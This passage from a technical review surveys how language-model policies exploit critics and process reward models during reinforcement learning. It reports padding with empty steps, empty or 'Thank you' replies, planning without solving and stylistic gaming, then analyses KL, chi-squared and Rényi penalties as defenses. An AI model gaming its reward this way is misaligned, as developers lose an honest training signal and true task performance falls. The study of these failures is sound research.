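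A larger critic doesn't make up for missing experience. *Bringing Value Models Back* trained standard critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one policy's success, and the larger ones were no more accurate. Critics that reasoned in words before giving a value became more accurate with size. Their squared error was 20 percent lower than a standard critic's on familiar kinds of problems and about 50 percent lower on competition mathematics and science questions. That test changed the problems but not the policy, so it doesn't show whether a policy would take longer to exploit such critics.

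The same paper found that GPT-5 predicted a policy's results much less accurately than an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on them, even though GPT-5 was given the problem, the partial solution and the policy's average success rate. Being good at mathematics isn't enough to predict where a particular policy will go wrong. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, like Bai and colleagues, kept training the critic alongside the policy, so their results don't show how much variety a frozen critic needs.

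## Exploitation of step-level process reward models

RFPO reduced each response to one critic value, and its policy still exploited the critic's length bias. A process reward model gives the policy more to exploit because it scores every step. The policy can change the number of steps, their boundaries, and their wording without improving the answer. It controls the boundaries because developers usually split a response wherever the policy writes a blank line or a special tag. PRIME keeps refitting its token scores on new outcomes, but the process reward models in this section stay frozen while the policy trains.

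### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

The developer has to combine the step scores into a reward, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a process reward model scores three responses to "What is 17 × 24?"

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in three steps | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, with four padding steps such as "24 is an even number" | Six at 0.9, and 0.2 for "17 × 20 = 320" | 5.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
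| "We can split 24 into 20 and 4", then nothing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded wrong answer the higher reward, because every step with a positive score adds to the total. Taking the minimum step score instead ranks the correct solution far above the padded one, but an extra step can then only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so the safest response is a single true sentence that never reaches an answer.

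In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, adding a process reward model's step scores to the checker's result. The policy learned to exploit the sum of the step scores by following its working with many tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response, the process reward model scored the useful steps between 0.93 and 0.98 and the empty ones between 0.12 and 0.20. Because each empty step still added to the return, the total reached 146, whereas a correct answer added 1.

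Two repairs keep the total reward from growing with the number of steps, and both stabilized training when tested. One subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so no step can add to the total. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, which telescopes like the shaping rewards described earlier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same kind of padding in a model that learned to repeat identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

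### PURE and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum directly. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions. It was slightly better than earlier models at finding the first error in a solution. Their method, PURE, replaces each step's score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

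and then adds up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the padded response in the table gets a total of 0.204 instead of 5.60. Steps up to and including the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get almost no credit or blame.

In one of their training examples, a nine-step response began with three planning steps and then made several errors. With the sum, and ignoring the baseline, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. The fourth step had a high score of 0.90, but its advantage was −0.17 because of the errors that followed. Updating on these advantages teaches the policy to plan and then avoid starting the solution. With the minimum (at T = 1), all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step received the largest penalty, −0.32.

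On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum of the step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, below the starting model's 39.5. With the minimum step score, the policy improved for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the process reward rose while verified accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues eventually saw this in every run that used only process rewards. Both rules used the same step scores, so the choice between them can change the onset of exploitation about tenfold.

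### Planning without solving, one step, and no steps

Cheng and colleagues describe three patterns of exploitation. In the first, which came from summing the step rewards, the policy plans a solution at length and never carries it out. An agent trained to edit video did something similar in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026). It kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell after update 30. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem.

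In another pattern, the policy stops writing blank lines, so the whole response counts as one step. Cheng and colleagues traced this to a baseline that penalized responses with more steps by subtracting an average score for every step.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found the same collapse to a single step with a reward that looks neutral. Their process reward model is a language model that judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole response. One of their rewards gives each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps. They attribute the collapse to this division, since a lone step earns 1 while each of nine steps earns only 1/9. But the nine steps also add up to 1, so the division alone can't favour the shorter response, though subtracting a baseline can. Suppose one response has one step and another has nine, all correct. The average reward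 over the ten steps is 0.2, and subtracting it from every step leaves the one-step response with a total of +0.8 and the nine-step response with 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8.

Another of their rewards had the opposite effect. It gave 40 percent of the weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60 percent to the final verdict. A response with one wrong step out of four has a share of 0.75. If the policy splits the other three steps into 19, the share rises to 0.95 and the reward rises by 0.08, even though the error remains. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, the policy solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, when it broke simple additions into several calculations.

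In the last of PURE's patterns, the policy outputs something irrelevant, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or an empty response, and the process reward model scores it highly. The model judges each step only from the text so far, so it can't account for the missing solution that should follow. This failure ended the run at step 270. Using the minimum step reward favors such responses, as the last row of the table above suggests, because a response with no mathematics has no mathematical error to lower the minimum.

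### How much a few verified answers help

Cheng and colleagues added a checker's results for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, because a checker gives no reward for "Thank you". Training then stayed stable when they took the minimum of the step rewards, but still collapsed at step 25 when they took the sum.

The mixed reward also gave the best benchmark results. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 for the checker alone. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for process rewards alone, but the individual benchmark scores average 48.3. Nearly all of the mixed reward's gain over the checker came from AMC 2023, a benchmark of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5 instead of 60. On the other four benchmarks it was ahead by less than a point. The two other starting models gained more evenly, finishing 2 to 3 points above process rewards alone. All these scores come from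 the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include the damage from later exploitation.

Verifying answers doesn't prevent exploitation when the checker also misses the flaw. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed reward with the process rewards doubled. Wrong responses were already long and repetitive, which did no harm. At step 361, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers began to appear, and the checker rewarded them because it checks only the final answer. The process reward model didn't penalize them either, since its training data contained no such text. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

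Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on these repetitive correct responses. When they gave such responses no reward, training still collapsed, which they attribute to the policy switching to paraphrased repetition that their detector missed. The repetition may instead have been a symptom of some other instability. They report no matched run at the normal weight, so it is unclear how much doubling the weight contributed.

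### Human labels and a language model's own labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used PURE's code to test whether the labels used to train a process reward model affect how soon a policy exploits it. They trained two reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter language model on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised one learned from the human labels. The unsupervised one learned to place the first error where it was most plausible according to the language model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step.

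The supervised and unsupervised models were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0 and 60.1 percent respectively, but they behaved very differently when used as rewards.

| Policy | Supervised model | Unsupervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exploited around iteration 30 | Exploited around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exploited within 50 iterations | No exploitation in 532 iterations |
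| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Exploited after several hundred iterations | No exploitation in 532 iterations |

Policies trained on the supervised reward model ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses. With the unsupervised reward model, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step that scored 0.99, such as the two cases of an absolute-value equation, and then stopped.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third process reward model by ordinary supervised learning, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The policy no longer wrote empty responses and instead put a complete solution into one long step. The kind of exploit therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, although it remains unknown why human labels led to high scores for empty text.

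On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained on the unsupervised model also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. It trained for more steps before it began to exploit its reward, but it may have moved less from the reference policy by that point.

These runs also weaken the case for adding a few verified answers. As in PURE, Gadetsky and colleagues used the checker on a tenth of the data, but policies trained on the supervised reward model still exploited that model for all three starting models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exploitation even began earlier with the checker than without it. Cheng and colleagues halved the learning rate for PURE's runs with process rewards alone and Gadetsky and colleagues didn't, which may explain part of the difference between those results. But both groups used the same rate in the mixed runs, so learning rate can't explain the difference there. The groups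 used different process reward models, and whether checking a tenth of the data is enough may depend on the model.

### Rewards for style

A policy can also keep its steps but change their style. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, the reward was the score at the last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4 percent, or about one problem in 30.

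In a test of what had raised the scores, a language model rephrased the trained policy's responses to new problems without changing the mathematics. The starting policy's responses averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased ones 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so rephrasing itself probably explains little of the drop.

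The other 57 percent isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy barely changed. The policy may have learned to write more elaborate mathematics that was still wrong. The problems were also far too hard for this policy, which had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Easier problems would better test whether a policy that can improve its accuracy still raises its reward through style.

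Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with a process reward model from Qwen, using the minimum step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. They also searched directly for token sequences that raise the scores of wrong solutions, and found some process reward models much more vulnerable than others.

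### More attempts and ensembles for an agent

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* shows that a policy can exploit step scores even when training does not sum them. Its method, AgentPRM, trains a 3-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text game, where each step is one turn. The process reward model predicts eventual success from the current turn, which makes it a critic in this report's terms. The policy writes alternative turns, and training favours the one with the higher score. Adding turns to the task therefore earns no reward directly.

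In the overoptimization described earlier, the process reward model was fitted to 10,000 attempts, and the policy's success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent after training step 400. The paper sets out to compare this model with one fitted to 70,000 attempts, but it plots process reward alongside success only for the smaller dataset, so it doesn't show whether fitting the reward model to more attempts delays the decline.

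Another experiment in the paper indirectly supports using more data. With 10,000 attempts, one policy's success rate dropped from 64 to 32 percent before recovering. When the training targets were averaged with advantages estimated from 70,000 attempts by a weaker reference policy, success rose steadily to 82 percent. The extra attempts probably reduced the noise in the scores, but they also made the scores depend partly on which turns helped a different policy succeed.

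The paper also tested whether an ensemble could reveal overoptimization without the need to measure success. It trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, but all of their scores kept rising. As with the ensembles of reward models described earlier, agreement among the models did not protect against errors they shared.

### Whether denser scores fail sooner

A developer who switches from one score per response to a score for every step usually changes three things at once: how often the score arrives, how accurate it is, and how the scores are combined. A policy may exploit step-level scores faster because it gets more feedback to exploit, but the other two changes may also affect how fast it does so.

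Consider only the frequency. Let a response have step scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with sum S, where each score depends only on the text so far. If the whole sum arrives at the end, every step gets credit for S. If each score arrives with its step, then step t gets credit for

$$\sum_{k \ge t} r_k = S - \sum_{k<t} r_k .$$

The subtracted part depends only on the text before step t, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. Padding would increase the total reward just as much if the policy received the sum all at once. Spreading the reward across steps makes the updates less noisy, so the policy may need fewer updates to learn whatever the score rewards, including the score's mistakes.

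Two papers come close to testing whether denser rewards make exploitation start sooner. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) spreads a reward model's score for a finished response over its tokens. The paper proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and training became faster and more stable. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) derives a learned score from two small language models. In a preliminary training experiment, it gave the same score as a reward either every few tokens or only at the end, and the denser version raised both the learned score and a gold score. Both papers isolate density as a cause of faster learning. Neither measures how soon the true score starts to fall under each reward schedule, so they don't establish that density makes exploitation start sooner.

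The comparisons that do show exploitation change more than whether the reward scores individual steps or the finished response. In experiments by Gao, Xu and colleagues, the policy padded its responses when it was rewarded with step scores, but not when a model scored only the finished response. The two rewards came from different models, and only the step scores were summed.

Rahman and colleagues trained policies on three reward models that each gave one verdict per response. Two of the models judged the individual steps of the response first. Without format rules, the policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the models gave these responses full marks. The policies exploited the two step-judging models within 50 to 100 training steps and the third at about step 400, even though all three gave rewards equally often. When format rules allowed only one answer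 and no text after it, the model that explained its judgement of each step produced the best policy of the three.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a difference in the other direction when it compared a reward for passing every test with partial credit for each test passed on coding tasks. Exploitation took hold slightly later with partial credit, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Policies discovered their first exploits at about the same time under both rewards, but those exploits earned a smaller advantage with partial credit. If honest attempts average 0.5 instead of 0, an exploit that scores 1 exceeds them by only half as much. The partial-credit reward, which the paper calls dense, is still one number per response and doesn't come from a learned model.

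Comparing methods by training steps can also exaggerate the benefit of dense scores. With process rewards, PURE matched the accuracy of training with the checker in about 30 percent of the steps. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a different step reward, which estimates each step's value by sampling continuations from it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward was ahead of standard GRPO after the same number of updates, but it finished 14.3 points behind when both methods used the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind when they had the same training time. A process reward model doesn't need to sample continuations, so it should add less computation, but a comparison by steps alone still leaves that computation out.

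## KL regularization as a defense

Gadetsky and colleagues penalized their policies for moving away from the reference policy, but several still learned to exploit a frozen process reward model. They used the standard penalty, the KL divergence from the reference policy multiplied by a weight, which they set to 0.001. Developers add this penalty to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the critic was accurate. How well it works depends on the weight and on how large the critic's rarest errors are.

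### The optimum under the penalty

With a score r and a penalty weight β, the policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where y is a response to a given prompt. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient in the overoptimization laws.) Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

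The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The other term is never positive and is zero only at π = π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by e^(r/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, states the same result for pairs. Under the best policy, the odds between two samples are their odds under the reference policy times e^(score gap/β). If the two are equally likely under the reference policy, their odds depend only on the gap between their critic scores and on β.

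Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 40 percent of the time. The critic scores correct answers 1 and ordinary wrong answers 0, but one response in 1,000 is a wrong answer that it mistakenly scores 2.

| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Overrated wrong | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 59.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 81.9% | 16.6% | 1.5% | 0.41 |
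| 0.25 | 85.9% | 2.4% | 11.7% | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 72.4% | 0.7% | 26.9% | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% | 6.71 |

Lowering β helps at first, because correct answers become more likely relative to ordinary wrong ones. But overrated answers also become more likely relative to correct ones, by a factor of e^(1/β), which outweighs their 400-to-1 disadvantage once β falls below 0.167. Accuracy peaks at 89.1 percent when β is about 0.31. Below that, accuracy falls while the average score keeps rising, from 0.40 at the top of the table to 1.98 at the bottom.

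A binary score would remove most of the danger. If the critic gave every accepted answer a 1, the probabilities of correct and overrated answers would grow by the same factor, and the share of correct answers would approach 99.75 percent as β shrank. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching limit for best-of-n sampling. If a fraction p of responses is correct and the critic accepts every correct response and a fraction α of the wrong ones, the share of correct selections can't exceed p/(p + (1 − p)α). In its tests, a process reward model from Qwen accepted 69 percent of wrong steps. A critic that accepted wrong answers at that rate could raise a policy from 40 percent correct to at most 49 percent.

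This limit describes the optimum with a small penalty. With no penalty, a policy that writes only wrong answers the critic accepts scores as well as one that writes only correct answers. A penalty isn't always necessary, though, since RFPO's thresholded runs stayed stable without one.

### What a given KL divergence guarantees

Let X be the critic's error, the proxy score minus the true score, with mean μ under the reference policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

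$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{s(X-\mu)}\big] \le e^{s^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Roughly, large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The formula for the optimum bounds how far a policy can raise the average error. No policy has a penalized objective above β log Z, whatever the score. Taking s(X − μ) as the score, with s positive and a weight of 1, gives

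$$s\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{s(X-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by s leaves a bound of D_KL/s + sσ²/2, which is smallest at s = √(2 D_KL)/σ. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The true score improves by at least the gain in proxy score minus the largest possible increase in the critic's average error. With σ = 0.3, a policy that has drifted 2 nats can have raised the average error by at most 0.6, so if its proxy score rose by 1, its true score rose by at least 0.4. At 8 nats the limit is 1.2, so the same gain in proxy score would not guarantee any improvement in true score. The bound holds for every policy at a given divergence, and it doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality.

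σ is hard to find, and it can be much larger than the standard deviation of the errors. Consider a critic that is exact except for one response in 1,000, which it overrates by 1. The standard deviation of its errors is 0.032, and using that for σ would limit the increase in average error to 0.06 at a KL divergence of 2 nats. But with the same 2 nats, a policy can raise the average error to about 0.39 by choosing the overrated response 39 percent of the time. The correct σ for this critic is 0.27.

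Any critic that outputs a probability has bounded errors, so the guarantee always applies to it with σ = 1, but it doesn't help much. At a KL divergence of half a nat, it allows the average error to rise by 1, which is the difference between certain failure and certain success.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If very large errors are not rare enough, no σ exists and the guarantee disappears. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x of at least 1. The average error is 2, and one response in 100 million has an error above 10,000. Now let a policy give those extreme responses 1 percent probability and otherwise behave like the reference policy. The divergence is

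$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.138 - 0.010 \approx 0.13 \text{ nats}.$$

Errors above 10,000 average 20,000, so the policy's average error is about 202. If the error were sub-Gaussian, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by only about 0.5σ. The policy's true score has barely changed, because 99 percent of its responses come from the same distribution as before.

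Raising the threshold reduces the divergence further. If the policy gives 0.01 percent probability to errors above a million, the average is still about 202, but the divergence is only 0.0017 nats. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum for any β. The KL penalty also fails with lighter tails, although the divergence is larger. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−√x), giving 1 percent probability to errors above 10,000 raises the average from 2 to about 104, with a divergence of 0.94 nats.

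*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The result also holds for language models, where each token extends the text deterministically and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true score is light-tailed, such a policy can end up no better than the starting policy, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

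Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true score are independent and both light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true score grows without limit as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. The assumption of an unlimited true score also fails for tasks like mathematics, where an answer can't be better than correct.

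These theorems show that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Best-of-n sampling, for example, would need about a million samples to pick one of the errors above 10,000 even 1 percent of the time, and its KL divergence would be 12.8 nats instead of 0.13. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in many settings where developers rely on KL regularization, such as when they cap the KL divergence or hold it at a fixed target. In that case, once a policy earns a huge reward from rare exploits, it gains more by making those exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good. Kwa and colleagues support this with an informal model rather than a proof.

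Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama responses, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

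They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the example above, by contrast, a small increase in KL divergence produced a large gain in reward.

The measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models, but they don't rule out ordinary exploitation. If the reference policy reaches a blind spot once in a million responses, 16,000 samples have a 98 percent chance of missing it. In the table above, an error of 2 points on one response in 1,000 was enough to ruin the policy at β = 0.1. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect rewards succeeds.

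### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence charges for the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, which is why a millionfold increase can be cheap. The chi-squared divergence charges for the square:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the 1 percent shift that cost 0.13 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 5,000.

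The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler guarantee than the one for KL divergence. The average error rises by at most the standard deviation of the errors under the reference policy times √(2 D_χ²). This needs only a finite standard deviation, which a developer can estimate from checked samples, though rare large errors make the estimate unreliable. (The 1/x² example has an infinite one, so even this guarantee doesn't cover it.)

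A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much of that accuracy is lost when the policy changes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, a training method based on this property that changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. This corresponds to penalizing both the chi-squared and KL divergences. The method includes the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that DPO relies on.

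If scores range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β) under the KL penalty, and by up to about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the table's example, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty is correct 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent under the best KL penalty.

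Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties with an example that has four possible responses. With their parameter n set to 100, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5 percent of the time, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response is worth 0.5. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the training data and the reward model confuses the two. Using only the formulas for the optimal policies, I calculate that at the best β for each penalty, the KL-regularized policy averages 0.418 and the chi-squared policy averages 0.490, close to the 0.5 from always giving the safe response.

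For any β up to 1/(2 ln n), the KL-regularized policy performs worse than the safe response by an amount that doesn't vanish as n grows. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that larger values of β also fail.

The stronger penalty also limits improvement. Raising the probability of a correct response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 produces a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,250. A chi-squared penalty therefore suits a policy that already gives good answers fairly often, but it hinders a policy that has to learn good answers it rarely gives. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same mixture of penalties for data that include ratings as well as preferences.

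In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related family called Rényi divergences. Each divergence has an order, and higher orders penalize large increases in probability more severely. An order of 1 gives the KL divergence, and an order of 2 gives a logarithmic version of the chi-squared divergence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a small frozen reward model and used a stronger one as the gold model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 0.5 becomes about 0.004, but every response keeps its rank.

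When the rewards had heavy tails, the gold score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast when the policy searched for token sequences that fool a reward model, without any artificial change to the rewards. But they gave every penalty a weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, and a larger weight on the KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

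Another objection is that a KL penalty on actions can miss large changes in which states the policy reaches. For example, a driver who steers very slightly to the left at every moment soon reaches places the reference driver never goes. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Laidlaw and colleagues that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing changes in how often the policy visits each state. This problem matters less in text generation if the penalty covers whole responses, because the probabilities of the responses determine how often the policy reaches each prefix.

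### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty weights with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy was the same with or without a penalty, whatever its weight. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

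The weight on the KL penalty, β, determines where the policy stops, as a rough calculation shows. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If it grows by 0.5 per unit of d, the policy maximizes 0.5d − βd² and settles at d = 0.25/β. A weight of 0.05 stops it at 25 nats and a weight of 0.025 at 100 nats. If the true score peaks at 55 nats, the first policy stops short of the peak and the second goes well past it. A developer needs to know where the peak is to choose the right weight, just as they would to stop the run by hand.

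Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The penalty helped in other experiments. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had been trained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses. In offline reinforcement learning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a KL penalty to improve policies against a frozen critic. Policies trained by Ostrovski and colleagues without any constraint collapsed. Coste and colleagues needed both an ensemble and a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimization with PPO.

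Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained a model to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the KL penalty, the policy easily earned a high reward, but its text became less natural as measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. The penalty lowers perplexity almost by construction, because it keeps the policy close to a language model.

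Most of this evidence is compatible with the KL penalty having the same effect as early stopping. A run without a penalty drifts further from the initial policy in the same number of steps, so it can finish worse even if the penalty only slows the drift. Testing whether the penalty does more than this requires comparing true scores at the same KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did.

One result suggests that reward hacking depends on how the policy is trained as well as how far it moves from the initial policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so k stages should end at the same optimum as one stage with a KL weight of β/k. The proxy scores roughly matched this prediction, but the true score was significantly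 higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to how training proceeds, since the two methods have the same optimum.

### PPO's limit on each update

PPO also restricts how far a policy can move, but only relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so it limits the drift per update and not the total. If every update moves the policy by 0.01 nats in the same direction, the square roots of these divergences (0.1 each) add up to 10 over 100 updates, which puts the policy about 100 nats from where it started. A KL penalty against a fixed reference policy would grow with each of these updates.

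PPO's limit on how fast the policy changes can still affect exploitation. Gao and colleagues noted that this limit makes divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly, and that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. Runs that make only one update per batch don't have this protection.

### Small averages can hide large changes

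Developers usually apply the KL penalty token by token. Ramamurthy and colleagues, for example, subtract

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

from the reward at each token. (Their paper prints the two logarithms in the opposite order, which would reward drift and is presumably a misprint.) Over a response, these terms add up to the log-ratio for the whole text.

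The same total KL can come from large changes to a few tokens or small changes to many. Suppose a policy changes five tokens in a 1,000-token response by 3 nats each and no others. The average is 0.015 nats per token, which looks negligible on a training chart. But 3 nats is enough to raise a token's probability from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent, so a combination of five such tokens that the reference policy would write about three times in 10 million attempts now appears almost every time. Spread evenly, the same 15 nats would only raise each token's probability from, say, 50 percent to 59 percent.

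A KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting a token-level critic, because changing a few tokens may be enough to produce outputs that the critic scores too highly. If five tokens add a total of 15 to the KL term and raise the score by 1, the exploit increases the regularized objective whenever the KL weight β is below 1/15, or about 0.067. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.015.

Some programs average the penalty over the tokens instead of summing it. Kwa and colleagues also define the divergence for language models as an average over states. With the same weight, averaging would make the penalty in this example 1,000 times smaller. It would also favour padding, because the policy could halve its average divergence by writing another 1,000 tokens exactly as the reference policy would.

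Ending a response early takes only one token. If the reference policy would stop after the opening sentence 0.1 percent of the time, stopping there 99 percent of the time adds 6.8 nats of KL divergence. At Gadetsky and colleagues' weight of 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.01, far too little to outweigh a process reward model's score of nearly 1 for the opening sentence. One such failure was visible in their KL chart, where the divergence rose sharply when the policy trained on human labels collapsed. An exploit in the middle of a long response would be much harder to see in an average, so a developer would also need to record the largest per-token divergences.

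Errors in step scores can also compound. Agrawal and colleagues apply the formula for the optimum to a single step, where overrating the step makes it more likely. If the policy instead maximizes the sum of the step scores, the errors add up in the exponent. With β = 0.1, overrating one step by 0.1 multiplies the response's weight by about 2.7, and overrating ten steps by 0.1 each multiplies it by about 22,000.

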